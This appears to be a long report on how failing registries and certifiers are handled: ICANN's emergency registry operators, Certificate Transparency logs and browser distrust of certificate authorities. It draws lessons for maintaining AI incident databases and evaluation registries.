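A better monitor would measure work that requires an editor's judgement. It could track the age of the oldest undecided submission and the date an editor last rejected a report or merged two incidents. It could also submit a real incident that the database had missed and time the decision. The editors should not know which submissions are tests, or they could handle those promptly and neglect the rest.

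### How ICANN replaces a failed registry

ICANN, a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has a formal scheme for handling maintainers that fail. It contracts with companies called registries to run domain endings such as .wed. Each registry keeps the master list of names with its ending, and other companies, called registrars, sell those names to the public. If a registry shut down without a replacement, every website and email address with its ending could stop working.

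The current registry agreement, which ICANN (2026) approved on 12 March, sets the monitoring rules and thresholds. Together with ICANN's contracts with its stand-in operators, it produces this sequence:

1. The registry regularly deposits its registration data with an escrow provider. Serious problems with the deposits can themselves trigger a takeover.
2. ICANN's probes around the world test name resolution, which lets computers find a website from its name, every minute. They test the registration and lookup services every five minutes. A service counts as down if at least 51% of the probes find it unavailable.
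3. When downtime reaches 10% of a takeover threshold, ICANN's emergency staff contact the registry and help it look for the fault. That means 24 minutes for name resolution and 144 minutes for registration or lookup.
4. ICANN may bring in a stand-in after four hours of name-resolution downtime in a week, or 24 hours for registration or lookup. The four-hour limit also applies to DNSSEC, the signatures that let computers check that an answer about a name is genuine.
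5. The escrow provider releases the data, and the stand-in runs the essential services.
6. The original registry resumes control, a successor takes over, or ICANN removes the ending from the internet.

Several details make the measurements harder to distort. ICANN discards results for name resolution if fewer than 20 probes are working, so a fault in its own equipment should not count against a registry. It also carries out real transactions through a test registrar, and the registry must treat this registrar and the probes like any other user. However, ICANN suspends escalation during an outage that the registry has declared, so a failing registry could delay help by declaring one.

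The February draft of the agreement (ICANN, 2026) doesn't require ICANN to wait for a threshold. A registry can ask for a stand-in, and ICANN can appoint one when the registry's contract ends. If a domain ending has no customers, ICANN can temporarily remove it from the internet instead.

An earlier draft would have let ICANN act before any essential service failed. ICANN removed that power, and ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) records that commenters generally welcomed the clearer triggers. But without that power, customers may lose service before ICANN steps in, even when the failure is foreseeable.

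### What the stand-in does

ICANN has three stand-in operators under contract: Nominet in Britain, CIRA in Canada and CNNIC in China. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* limits them to name resolution, registration, lookup, data deposits and DNSSEC signing. They do not take over any web hosting or analytics that the failed registry sold.

ICANN's *Emergency Back-End Registry Operator Agreement* (2019), its contract with CIRA until 2024, divided the work between the two organisations. ICANN alone decided when to declare an emergency and whom to appoint. It put one person, the event director, in charge of instructing CIRA, warning registrars and retrieving the data from escrow. CIRA had no duty to help the people who had bought domain names. It had to pass an inspection before ICANN could assign it a failed registry, and the contract provided for a practice exercise each year from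 the second year. Either side could end the contract without giving a reason if it gave 270 days' notice.

| CIRA's work | Fee under the 2019 contract |
|---|---|
| Remaining on standby | $40,000 a year |
| Passing the inspection or a practice exercise | $10,000 each |
| Taking over a registry | $10,000, plus a monthly fee based on its number of domains |
| Handling an especially difficult takeover | Up to $30,000 extra |
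| Transferring the registry to a successor | $20,000 |

Unavailable staff, poor documentation and faulty data could all make a takeover "difficult", so a registry that kept good records was easier to replace.

ICANN has also tested the scheme on a live domain ending. When the Korean conglomerate Doosan gave up .doosan, which it had never really used, ICANN had Nominet take it over temporarily, according to *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand* on the domain industry news site Domain Incite. ICANN could test the technical handover this way without putting customers at risk, but not how well the scheme would cope with thousands of them.

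### Who pays

For the domain endings that companies applied for in 2012, each registry had to arrange funding for a stand-in operator in case it failed. This funding, called a Continued Operations Instrument, was either a bank's letter of credit or cash in escrow, and ICANN could use it to pay the stand-in. It covered three years of essential services if the registry's contract ended in its first five years, and one year if it ended in the sixth. After that, the registry no longer had to provide cover.

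Shortly before applications opened, ICANN set the price at $18,000 to $300,000, depending on how many domains the applicant expected to manage. It based these figures on quotes from 14 potential stand-ins. Registries had proposed a shared fund instead, with each applicant paying a flat $50,000. They argued that small companies would otherwise have to set aside money they needed to stay in business. Domain Incite reports that trademark groups replied that a shared fund would make strong applicants subsidise weak ones and lead to more failures. ICANN kept the individual instruments.

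They proved expensive to administer. ICANN's *Plan to eliminate the Continued Operations Instrument in subsequent rounds* (2023) cites the burden of managing almost 2,000 of them at the peak. Even at the lowest price, that many would have tied up nearly $36 million in cash or credit. By December 2023 there had been two takeovers, and only one had drawn on an instrument. The other came after its six years of cover had ended, so ICANN paid from its operating budget (ICANN 2023). The dates suggest that .wed was the takeover that drew on an instrument and .desi was the one ICANN paid for.

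For new domain endings, ICANN now plans to use application fees to pay for failures in the first six years, and the current agreement omits the instrument. This is close to the shared fund it had rejected. ICANN expects so few failures that it doesn't think the change will raise the fee.

### The registries that failed

| Ending | Takeover | Domains at the time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
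| .wed | December 2017 | 39 | Lookup was off for a week |
| .desi | October 2023 | 1,743 | The company gave up |
| .nowruz | July 2024 | About a dozen | Lookup downtime |
| .pars, .shia, .tci and .xn--mgbt3dhd | July 2024 | No customers | Lookup downtime |
| .gdn | None by July 2024 | About 11,000 | Repeated lookup downtime |

Atgron, the American company behind .wed, sold names to engaged couples for about $50 a year and wanted $30,000 to renew them after two years, so that each name would become free for the next couple. Only one registrar agreed to sell .wed names, and by late 2017 39 domains remained. ICANN appointed a stand-in operator on 7 December 2017, according to the statement reproduced in DomainGang's *Wedding crashed*.

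Atgron may have provoked the takeover. Its contract with the company running its servers was about to expire, and Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* reports that it turned off its lookup service for a week, hoping to keep customers' domains working. If so, Atgron got free operation for its customers by deliberately crossing the threshold. This was good for the couples, but it shows how a guaranteed rescue can encourage a maintainer to stop paying for its own continuity.

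Desi Networks, the small Maryland firm behind .desi, gave up in July 2023 after selling few names. Nominet confirmed in October that it would take over. Nearly 300 registrars could sell .desi names and about 70 had customers, so this was a fuller test than .wed.

ICANN (2024) announced on 3 July that the domain ending .nowruz would enter the emergency scheme. Murphy (2024) reports in *ICANN takes over gTLD after Whois failures* that its owner, Asia Green IT System, had lost its contract with the company that ran its servers, and that the company had been switching off services ever since. Asia Green's four other domain endings had broken the same rule, but nobody had registered names under them, so ICANN at first left them out. It added them the following week.

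By August 2019, ICANN was already pursuing Asia Green over unpaid fees and had spent months trying to reach anyone there. This silence did not trigger the thresholds because they measure whether services work. A registry's owner can disappear for years without triggering them if a contractor keeps the servers running. An incident database needs separate checks on its website and its editors for the same reason.

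Nominet reports that .nowruz was the first takeover in which the DNSSEC signatures stayed intact, thanks to cooperation from the outgoing contractor. A stand-in can't count on such help when the previous operator has disappeared.

### The ending that ICANN left alone

The Russian company that ran .gdn repeatedly crossed the takeover threshold. According to Domain Incite, ICANN's probes found excessive lookup downtime in April 2018, August 2019, and March and April 2021. The downtime in each of those two months of 2021 was long enough to allow a takeover. About 36 more hours of downtime followed, apparently in April 2022. ICANN's staff reached the company's emergency contact, who said they could not help.

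ICANN sent formal notices and set deadlines, but had not used its takeover power by July 2024. It may have had good reasons. The company repaired the service in 2021, and other .gdn websites still worked during the later outage. Moving 11,000 domains could have caused more trouble than the faulty lookup service did. But ICANN had not publicised the 2018 and 2019 failures, so customers couldn't judge whether its patience was reasonable.

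### The wait for a successor

ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives a preferred limit of 12 months for an emergency but allows it to last as long as necessary. Atgron contested the termination of its .wed contract through mediation and arbitration, so ICANN could not end the contract until October 2020. In 2021 ICANN announced an auction for .wed and expected to choose a winner by the end of the year. By July 2024, more than six years after the takeover, the auction had produced no result. IANA's *WHOIS Service* still listed .nowruz under the emergency programme in September 2026, over two years after its takeover.

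These delays did little harm, because a stand-in can keep a few existing names working almost indefinitely. The three domain endings that had customers had about 1,800 domains between them, so the scheme has never handled the failure of a large registry. Other companies have bought struggling registries before ICANN needed to act. An incident database is harder to sell, and it becomes less useful every month that it accepts no new incidents.

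### A stand-in for an AI incident database

An incident database could give its stand-in five functions, separating routine operation from editorial judgement:

| Function | The stand-in should | The stand-in must not |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Keep the site, search and downloads working at the usual address | Rewrite or reclassify records |
| Intake | Store, date and acknowledge new reports | Decide whether a report describes an incident |
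| Snapshots | Publish and deposit them on schedule | Change the format or licence |
| Urgent removals | Hide material temporarily when the law requires it, and log each case | Delete records permanently or settle disputes about them |
| Security | Renew the domain, restore backups and replace lost logins | Transfer the domain or choose the permanent successor |

The site should display the date editing stopped and the number of reports awaiting review, so readers don't mistake the backlog for a fall in AI incidents.

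The stand-in also needs legal permission in advance. The AI Incident Database's open licence excludes report texts and pending submissions, so the stand-in would need a separate contract to store them. The maintainers should set up limited logins for the stand-in beforehand too, since they may be unreachable when it needs access.

Suitable triggers might look like this:

| Sign of failure | Contact the maintainers | Consider a takeover |
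|---|---|---|
| The website is unavailable | After one day | After 14 days |
| Weekly snapshots stop | After two weeks | After eight weeks |
| No editor decides any submission | After 30 days | After 120 days, if three attempts at contact also fail |
| The domain is close to expiry | 30 days before | Seven days before, for renewal only |
| The maintainers ask for help or the organisation dissolves | Immediately | Immediately |

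These limits are much longer than ICANN's because most readers can use an old snapshot for a fortnight. Short limits would also give an attacker an easy way to force a takeover. CNNIC, one of ICANN's stand-ins, was once disrupted for up to half a day when attackers flooded its servers with traffic. The 120-day limit for editors is shorter than any rule that performed well in Avelino and colleagues' test, so it needs the additional evidence of failed attempts to contact them. A mistake would do less harm here because the stand-in could not change the records and the editors could return as soon as they answered.

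A panel should decide whether to declare a failure. It could have five members, such as an archivist, two researchers who use the data, a former editor and a funder's representative, and require three votes to act. The stand-in should not have a vote, because it earns fees from a takeover and may hope to keep the database permanently. Companies that appear in the database should not have a vote either.

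The panel needs some discretion, since a long outage might be almost over when it meets. It should publish a decision within seven days after any takeover threshold is crossed, and give its reasons if it chooses to wait. This would avoid repeating the secrecy around .gdn. Returning maintainers should get control back once they show they can do the work. ICANN's draft agreement makes a returning registry repay the cost of the emergency, but a small nonprofit might never be able to do that.

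A university or library might provide the service for much less than CIRA's standby fee, because a website with a few thousand records is simpler to run than a domain registry. The university or library should restore the latest snapshot at a private address once a year and check that searches, links and the intake form work.

Several institutions could share the cost of emergencies. Suppose ten of them each have a 5% chance of failing in a year, and running one in an emergency costs $60,000. The expected cost is 10 × 0.05 × $60,000, or $30,000 a year ($3,000 each). A shared reserve of $120,000 would pay for two failures, and the chance of three or more in one year is about 1%. If each institution set aside its own $60,000, they would need $600,000 in total. The 1% figure assumes that failures are independent, so the shared reserve would be much more likely to run out if one donor supported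 all ten.

ICANN's experience suggests planning for a long emergency even if everyone expects a short one. After six months, the panel could ask former editors to admit clear cases under the published guide and mark them as provisional. After 12 months, it should either appoint a permanent successor or close the database to new reports and show the final date of coverage on every page.

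## Spreading a register over several operators

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates, has several organisations running logs all the time, so the others carry on when one stops. A stand-in operator, by contrast, takes over only after a maintainer fails. Sixteen Certificate Transparency logs failed beyond repair between 2016 and 2025, but browser rules let websites with receipts from those logs keep working.

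### Receipts and how monitors detect tampering

Before these logs existed, certificates issued to the wrong people usually went unnoticed. Website owners can now search the logs for certificates they never asked for. Andrew Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, whose company monitors the logs, sets out the process:

1. A certificate authority drafts a "precertificate" with the details of the certificate it intends to issue.
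2. It submits the draft to several logs.
3. Each log returns a receipt, a signed and dated statement that it has accepted the submission. (The technical name is a signed certificate timestamp.)
4. The authority puts the receipts in the finished certificate.
5. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the receipts. If there are too few from logs it recognises, it refuses to load the site.

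A receipt is only the operator's promise to publish the certificate. On older logs the operator usually has 24 hours to do so, according to Transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*. The security company Hardenize points out that a certificate authority and two log operators could conspire to issue receipts for a certificate they never publish. Google therefore looks for certificates that have valid receipts but are missing from the logs.

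To stop an operator from quietly changing old entries, each log uses a structure called a Merkle tree. A program calculates a digest of every certificate, combines the digests in pairs, calculates a digest of each pair, and repeats this until one root digest remains. With four certificates, the calculation is:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

H is the digest function and h₁ to h₄ are the digests of the certificates. Changing any certificate changes the root. To prove that the third certificate is in the tree, the operator only has to supply h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), because anyone can calculate the rest. For 65 million certificates, a proof needs about 26 digests.

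The operator regularly signs and publishes the root along with the number of entries. Outsiders called monitors download the certificates, recalculate the root and compare it with the signed one. If the roots differ, or if the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the log has been altered or damaged. The operator could still show one version to monitors and another to a victim, and nobody would find out unless the monitors and the victim compared what they had received.

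*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how sensitive the check is. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor found that the first 65,569,149 certificates in the Yeti 2022 log did not produce the root its operator had signed. He traced the fault to one entry, then flipped each bit of its digest in turn until the result fitted the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit. The operator could not repair the log, because it had already signed the wrong root and could not feasibly construct a certificate to match it.

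Unlike an ordinary database, a transparency log cannot survive this error, because outsiders can't tell an honest correction from a dishonest one. Valsorda, who designed a newer kind of log, explains that restoring a backup doesn't help either, because it would drop entries that the operator has already signed. Because individual logs are fragile, the system relies on having several.

### What happens to certificates when a log fails

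Chrome gives each log one of six states, which Google Chrome defines in a guide for log operators:

| State | What it means | Effect on certificates with a receipt from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied and Google is testing the log | The receipt doesn't count |
| Qualified | The log has passed and joined Chrome's list | The receipt counts, but some older copies of Chrome don't know the log yet |
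| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that checks receipts knows the log | The receipt counts, and authorities can safely use the log for new certificates |
| Read-only | The operator accepts nothing new but keeps the log online | The receipt still counts |
| Retired | Chrome no longer relies on the log, usually because it broke the rules | An earlier receipt inside a certificate counts towards the total, but another must come from a live log |
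| Rejected | The log failed its application, or all its certificates have expired | The receipt doesn't count |

A log is live if it is qualified, usable or read-only. Google cannot tell deliberate rule-breaking from accidents, so it treats serious faults of either kind as grounds for retiring a log.

The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two of the receipts must come from different operators, and at least one must come from a log that is live when the browser checks. Apple and Firefox use the same numbers (Clint Wilson, 2021, *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*; Ben Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Chrome used to require a receipt from one of Google's own logs. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that rule with the two-operator requirement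 for certificates issued from 15 April 2022.

Suppose an authority issues a 90-day certificate on 1 March with receipts from logs A and B, which have different operators. On 1 April Chrome retires A after a long outage. The certificate still works, because A's receipt is older than the retirement and B is live. On 1 May Chrome retires B as well. The certificate still has two valid receipts, but neither comes from a live log, so Chrome rejects it about four weeks before it would have expired. The website's owner has to get a new one. The original would have kept working if B had become read-only instead, or if the authority had added a receipt from a third log.

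If Chrome had rejected A instead of retiring it, the certificate would have failed on 1 April, because only B's receipt would have counted. The retired state exists to prevent this. Google even used it in 2020 for a log whose private key had been compromised, although an attacker could have forged receipts with that key. Ayer defends the decision by arguing that old receipts only show that the authority took the precaution of using several logs. The receipt from a live log is the one that shows the certificate is public.

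The requirement for two operators proved useful in March 2025, when three logs run by the certificate authority DigiCert failed together. Two used Google's software and the third used DigiCert's own, so using different software did not prevent the failure. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, reports that new entries were arriving at 2 to 2.5 times the previous rate and that the databases were too small. Problems began on 3 March, and on 17 March Google wrote to DigiCert about late entries. Staff did not act on automatic alerts about the third log until 31 March, which the company put down to "alert fatigue, gaps in knowledge/training, and lack of clear ownership".

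In April, Chrome retired the two logs that used Google's software. DeBlasio (2025), in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*, told website owners with receipts inside their certificates that they didn't need to do anything, because any certificate that met Chrome's rules also had a receipt from another company's log. A fourth DigiCert log broke down that summer, and Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, gave owners the same advice. Testing a new log and getting it to users takes around 100 days, so new logs could not have filled the gap quickly, and the other operators needed spare capacity beforehand.

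### Why the logs failed

Ayer's 2025 talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures since 2016. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not continue.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log gave a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for several days | 5 | 3 |
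| The operator signed inconsistent roots | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the private key | 1 | 1 |

He blames six failures on logs that issue a receipt first and add the certificate later, and suspects the same cause in four more. Another six came from keeping the entries in a conventional database, which is harder to repair and scale. Fragile configuration and cosmic rays caused two each. Manual administration, a lack of resources and a security breach caused one each. He doesn't attribute any of the failures to a dishonest operator, although the logs exist to expose dishonesty.

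Ayer recommends that logs add a certificate before giving a receipt, store entries in plain files that never change, and use software that catches configuration mistakes. One operator ruined a log by also using its key for a test log, which newer software can detect. He estimates that these measures would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The upper figure equals the total number of failures from the causes these measures address, including four where he only suspects the cause. His estimate is one expert's judgement in hindsight, and newer software may fail in ways the old software did not. But the main causes are so ordinary that the lower figure is plausible, and better software would have helped more than stricter vetting of operators.

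### Logs with an end date

Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, usually six months long. A log for the first half of 2027 accepts certificates that expire between 1 January and 30 June. After 30 June, every certificate in it has expired, so the operator can archive the log and switch it off without affecting any website. The operator has meanwhile opened new logs for later dates.

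This keeps each log to a manageable size and makes succession easier. An operator who wants to leave can stop opening new logs and run the existing ones until they end, so nobody has to inherit an old key or a database they don't understand. Even so, Valsorda advises new operators to plan on staying for at least three years.

Operators also have to coordinate with browser makers when they close a log. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) announced a careful schedule for closing a log whose certificates had all expired. He made it read-only, archived it and took it offline on 19 January. But Chrome still listed it as usable, so monitors that tried to read it would raise alarms. Ayer objected that false alarms make real ones easier to ignore, and Valsorda put the log back online for readers within hours.

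Google's staff were changing the states by hand, in batches, and had not told operators how long to wait. They said they were working on software to reject each log automatically a week after its period ends. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, avoided the problem by waiting for Chrome to reject its older 2025 logs before shutting them down, according to McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*. Valsorda's log was too large to archive as one item at the Internet Archive, which has a limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item, so he and his colleagues offered it through BitTorrent file-sharing and asked for suggestions on where to store it long term.

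### Shared software and shared lists

Spreading a register over several operators protects it less if they all run the same program. Suvorov (2026) found in *Static CT Logs* that most logs of the newer kind used one of two programs, so a serious bug in either could disable many of them. But the newer programs make it cheaper to become an operator. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt's older logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services. Feisty Duck reports that Valsorda's log costs about $10,000 a year.

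The software that checks receipts can fail as well. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking signed software. A user could require entries from several logs, but the library counted the entries without checking that they came from different logs, so an attacker who controlled one log could meet the requirement alone.

The list of recognised logs is more centralised than the logs. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Google remove a log "at any time, and for any reason". Firefox and Edge use Chrome's list. Apple has its own list and can also retire a log at its discretion. If Google removed a sound log by mistake, Chrome, Firefox and Edge could stop accepting new receipts from it.

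Separate lists cause problems when they disagree. In late 2025 a Google employee set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one, so two new Google logs became usable in Chrome 40 days late. Two new DigiCert logs were missing from Apple's list. Ayer found 16 certificate authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, although the authorities could have used other logs that both lists marked as usable. Only five had fixed their systems by the time he published his findings, a week after his first public warning.

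Other programs came to depend on Chrome's list without Google's permission. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes an open-source library that many Android apps used to check receipts. One person maintained it in his spare time. The library downloaded Chrome's list whenever an app started, and crashed the app if the list was not in the expected format. Apps from McDonald's, UPS and several banks stopped working, which affected tens of millions of people. A change to the list had already crashed the library in 2022.

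Google has since stopped adding logs to the versions of the list that these libraries download. Google Chrome's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* also announced deliberate outages between July and November 2026, each lasting up to four hours and at most one every two weeks, to alert developers Google could not reach. Chrome itself, by contrast, stops checking receipts if its copy of the list is 70 days out of date, which reduces security somewhat but keeps websites working.

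DeBlasio (2026) says in *Welcome to mtcs@* that there are also "few incentives to operate a CT log" and that finding enough capacity has been difficult for years. Under its planned successor to the current system, Google would initially expect certificate authorities to run copies of each other's logs, so the organisations that need the service would have to help provide it.

### Logging evaluation results and model registrations

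The same design could protect an evaluation registry from a maintainer who changes or deletes scores. Suppose a university, a national library and a standards institute each run a log. An evaluator sends each of them a record of the model version, test, date and score, and gets a receipt back. A regulator accepts the result only if it has receipts from at least two operators. If the registry altered a score or closed, anyone could still show what the evaluator had submitted.

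Nobody can tell from a log alone whether a score is correct. Readers can spot hidden bad results only if the evaluator has to log each test plan before running the test, so that a plan with no result stands out. Even then, a developer could practise in private first. Somebody also has to read the entries. Website owners have a strong reason to look for false certificates in their own name, but a false test score might interest only competitors and a few researchers, so a regulator would probably need to pay for a monitor.

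Test results also need to last longer than certificates. If each log has an independent 5% chance of failing for good each year, these are the chances that every log behind a record fails while people still need it:

| How long people need the record | Two receipts | Three receipts | Five receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.016% | 0.0002% | Almost zero |
| Three years | 2.0% | 0.29% | 0.006% |
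| Ten years | 16% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

The 5% is invented, but the table shows why Apple once required more receipts for longer certificates, up to five for those lasting more than 39 months. An evaluation registry would do better to replace receipts as logs fail. Changing a receipt inside a certificate means issuing a new certificate, but a registry could store receipts beside each result and get a new one whenever a log retired. It would have to get the new receipt while another log could still confirm the original date.

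The logs could still have planned end dates. Each could accept one year's submissions and then close, and the other operators would record its final signed root in their current logs. Unlike an expired certificate, an old test result may still matter, so operators couldn't just switch off a closed log. Libraries would keep the closed logs, and anyone could use the final root to check that a library's copy was complete.

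When a developer updates or withdraws a model, the model registry should add a new entry that refers to the old one. For the EU's registry of high-risk systems, independent logs could hold a dated digest of every entry. The European Commission would keep its legal authority over the registry, and the logs would expose any later change to an entry. If the Commission's service failed, though, the logs could not register new systems in its place.

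Confidential entries should go into the logs only as digests, because an operator cannot delete an entry later. An attacker could work out a short record from its digest by trying every possible score until one matches, so the evaluator should add a long random number to the record before calculating the digest and keep that number secret. The logs should also accept submissions only from identified evaluators and developers. Certificate logs have a similar restriction, because otherwise anyone could fill them with worthless entries.

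The regulators who recognise these logs would have as much power as the browser makers. They should publish their reasons for adding or removing a log, and set closing dates that operators and monitors can read automatically. The flaw in sigstore-go shows why they should also check that the logs really have different operators.

### Why companies and governments have not shared incident data

An incident database is harder to spread over several operators than a certificate log. Certificate log operators will all record the same certificate if it comes from a recognised authority, but incident editors may disagree about whether a news story describes an incident. Independent logs could record every submission and editorial decision, which would stop anyone who captured the database from quietly deleting entries, but someone would still have to decide which submissions count as incidents.

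McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, wrote in June 2026 that he had always meant it to be part of a federated system in which companies and governments would collect and share incident data. That is why the database's steward is called a "Collaborative". After eight years, the system has not formed as he hoped.

For companies, McGregor blames liability, since plaintiffs could use written records of harm in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. He expects courts to treat AI systems as products in the same way. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without the word "incident".

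Powerful companies have reason to resist governments' collection of harm reports, because the reports could make the companies easier to sue. But governments have long experience of sharing information about security vulnerabilities, which people generally see as good for both companies and the public. McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label the data clearly as such and broaden the collection later. He thinks H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress that June, could help by defining kinds of incident and creating a path to federal reporting.

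He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it would do little for the shared record, because other companies and the public would never see the incidents. Liability is also only one participant's explanation for the companies' behaviour. A lack of staff, or disagreement about what counts as an incident, could also explain it.

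If he is right, adding more operators or better software would not bring in the missing reports. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to logs because browsers reject certificates without receipts, and publishing a certificate rarely harms the authority that issued it. A company that publishes a report of an incident may help the people suing it, and no customer or regulator rejects its product for lacking a receipt. Governments could change this by requiring reports of more kinds of incident, or by limiting the use of voluntary reports in court. Limiting their use in court might produce franker reports, but injured people could lose evidence they need.

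Groups that already work from public sources don't have to wait for new laws to spread a register among themselves. They could hold copies of each other's records, agree on a common format and give each group its own series of incident numbers. If one closed, the others would still have its records and could start covering its subjects, though they would have no more access to companies' private reports than before.

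## Withdrawing trust from a certifier without breaking what relies on it

When a certificate authority misbehaves, browser makers have to stop accepting its certificates, but most belong to website owners who did nothing wrong. Rejecting them all at once stops working sites from loading, while waiting lets the authority keep issuing certificates that nobody should trust. In 2011, browser makers cut an authority off almost overnight. They now usually reject only the certificates issued after a set date and accept older ones until they expire. A regulator that loses confidence in an AI audit body will face the same problem and have fewer tools to deal with it.

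### DigiNotar, WoSign and Symantec

The entries on browser makers' lists are root certificates, which hold the authorities' main public keys. An authority uses its root to approve intermediate certificates, whose keys it then uses to sign certificates for websites. If a browser maker removes a root, its browser normally rejects every certificate beneath it.

*The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020) reports that the attacker who broke into DigiNotar in 2011 obtained certificates for several domains, including Google's. When Mozilla, Google and Microsoft stopped trusting DigiNotar, they also stopped trusting its genuine customers' certificates. A more selective response would have been risky because no public logs showed which false certificates existed.

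Mozilla was gentler in 2016 with WoSign, a Chinese authority, and StartCom, which WoSign had bought without disclosing the purchase in time. WoSign had also backdated certificates to get around a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function. Mozilla rejected certificates that the two authorities issued after 21 October 2016 but kept accepting older ones, and did not remove the roots until January 2018. Google, Apple and Microsoft took similar steps.

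Customers had more than a year to move, but the rule relied on the start date in each certificate, which the authority itself writes. WoSign could have evaded the rule by backdating certificates again, as long as nobody noticed.

The distrust of Symantec caused more disruption. CLOSURE's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025), a blog post by David Adrian, explains why large authorities were so hard to remove in the 2010s. Authorities did not log every certificate, and until 2018 a certificate could last up to five years. Browser makers could not list all the certificates in use or wait for them to expire, so they had to reject existing certificates as well as new ones, and some people saw unexpected error pages. DigiCert acquired Symantec's certificate business.

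### How the date-based cutoff works

Google used a better method when it withdrew trust from Entrust in 2024. Chrome already required receipts from public logs, and the log operator dates each receipt. The method uses that date instead of the authority's:

1. Google attaches a cutoff date to the authority's root in Chrome's list.
2. When someone visits a website, Chrome finds the earliest receipt for its certificate.
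3. If that receipt dates from the cutoff or before, Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires.
4. If every receipt is later, Chrome shows a full-page warning.
5. Once all the older certificates have expired, Google can remove the root without affecting any site.

For Entrust, the last acceptable date was 11 November 2024. If a shop got a certificate that day, valid for the maximum of 398 days, its site would have worked until 14 December 2025. A shop that got its certificate a day later would have needed a different authority immediately. Entrust could not have helped the second shop by backdating its certificate, because the log would still have dated the receipt 12 November.

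An authority could cheat only if a log operator also lied. CLOSURE says there is no evidence that this has ever happened. If it did, Chrome could require every receipt to predate the cutoff, so that cheating would require several operators to lie together.

The cutoff can also be in the past. If investigators learn in May that an attacker has had an authority's key since 3 April, a cutoff of 2 April blocks anything the attacker could have made without affecting customers with older certificates. If an authority is careless but not immediately dangerous, a future cutoff gives customers time to plan. The authority can renew their certificates just before the date, giving each customer a full certificate lifetime to find a replacement authority.

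Entrust was in the second group. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) described six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and no measurable progress. It advised website owners to switch to another certificate authority as soon as they reasonably could, but they had until their existing certificates expired.

Mozilla set a cutoff of 30 November 2024 for Firefox but still applied it to the start date in the certificate. SSLMate's *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* argued that this had almost no security value, because Firefox did not yet require receipts and an authority could backdate its certificates. It proposed a rule based on expiry instead. If Firefox rejected every Entrust certificate that expired after 2 January 2026, 398 days after the cutoff, no backdated certificate would work after that day.

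SSLMate also found that the cutoff could fail outside browsers. Many other programs use Mozilla's list of roots, often in a simplified file format with no standard way to include a cutoff date. Some suppliers of these files left Entrust's roots in, so programs would keep accepting new Entrust certificates. Others removed the roots, so programs would reject even the old certificates that Mozilla meant to keep trusting. Site owners who served such programs had to replace their certificates before the cutoff.

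By 2026 the old certificates had expired, so Mozilla could finish withdrawing trust. Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, announced the complete removal of four roots belonging to AffirmTrust, an Entrust brand that Chrome's action had also covered. Two Entrust roots, which Mozilla now lists under the certificate authority Sectigo, lost their trust for websites.

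### Cutoffs since Entrust

Google has used the method several times since, with less notice:

| Authority | Google's main reason | Last accepted receipt | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | Six years of compliance failures | 11 November 2024 | Four and a half months |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Compliance failures and unmet promises | 31 July 2025 | Two months |
| Firmaprofesional | One root served websites and other purposes | 30 September 2026 | Under three months |
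| eMudhra, remaining root | Unconvincing answers about weak keys | 16 November 2026 | Under four weeks |

Short notice does less harm than it seems to, because it limits the time for getting another certificate from the old authority but doesn't shorten the life of existing ones. Google said its confidence in Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and Netlock, from Hungary, had fallen because of their behaviour over the previous year. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that Google might remove the two authorities faster, or restrict which domain names they could certify, if they broke its rules during the transition. Such a threat is useful because an authority that is about to be removed has little business left to protect.

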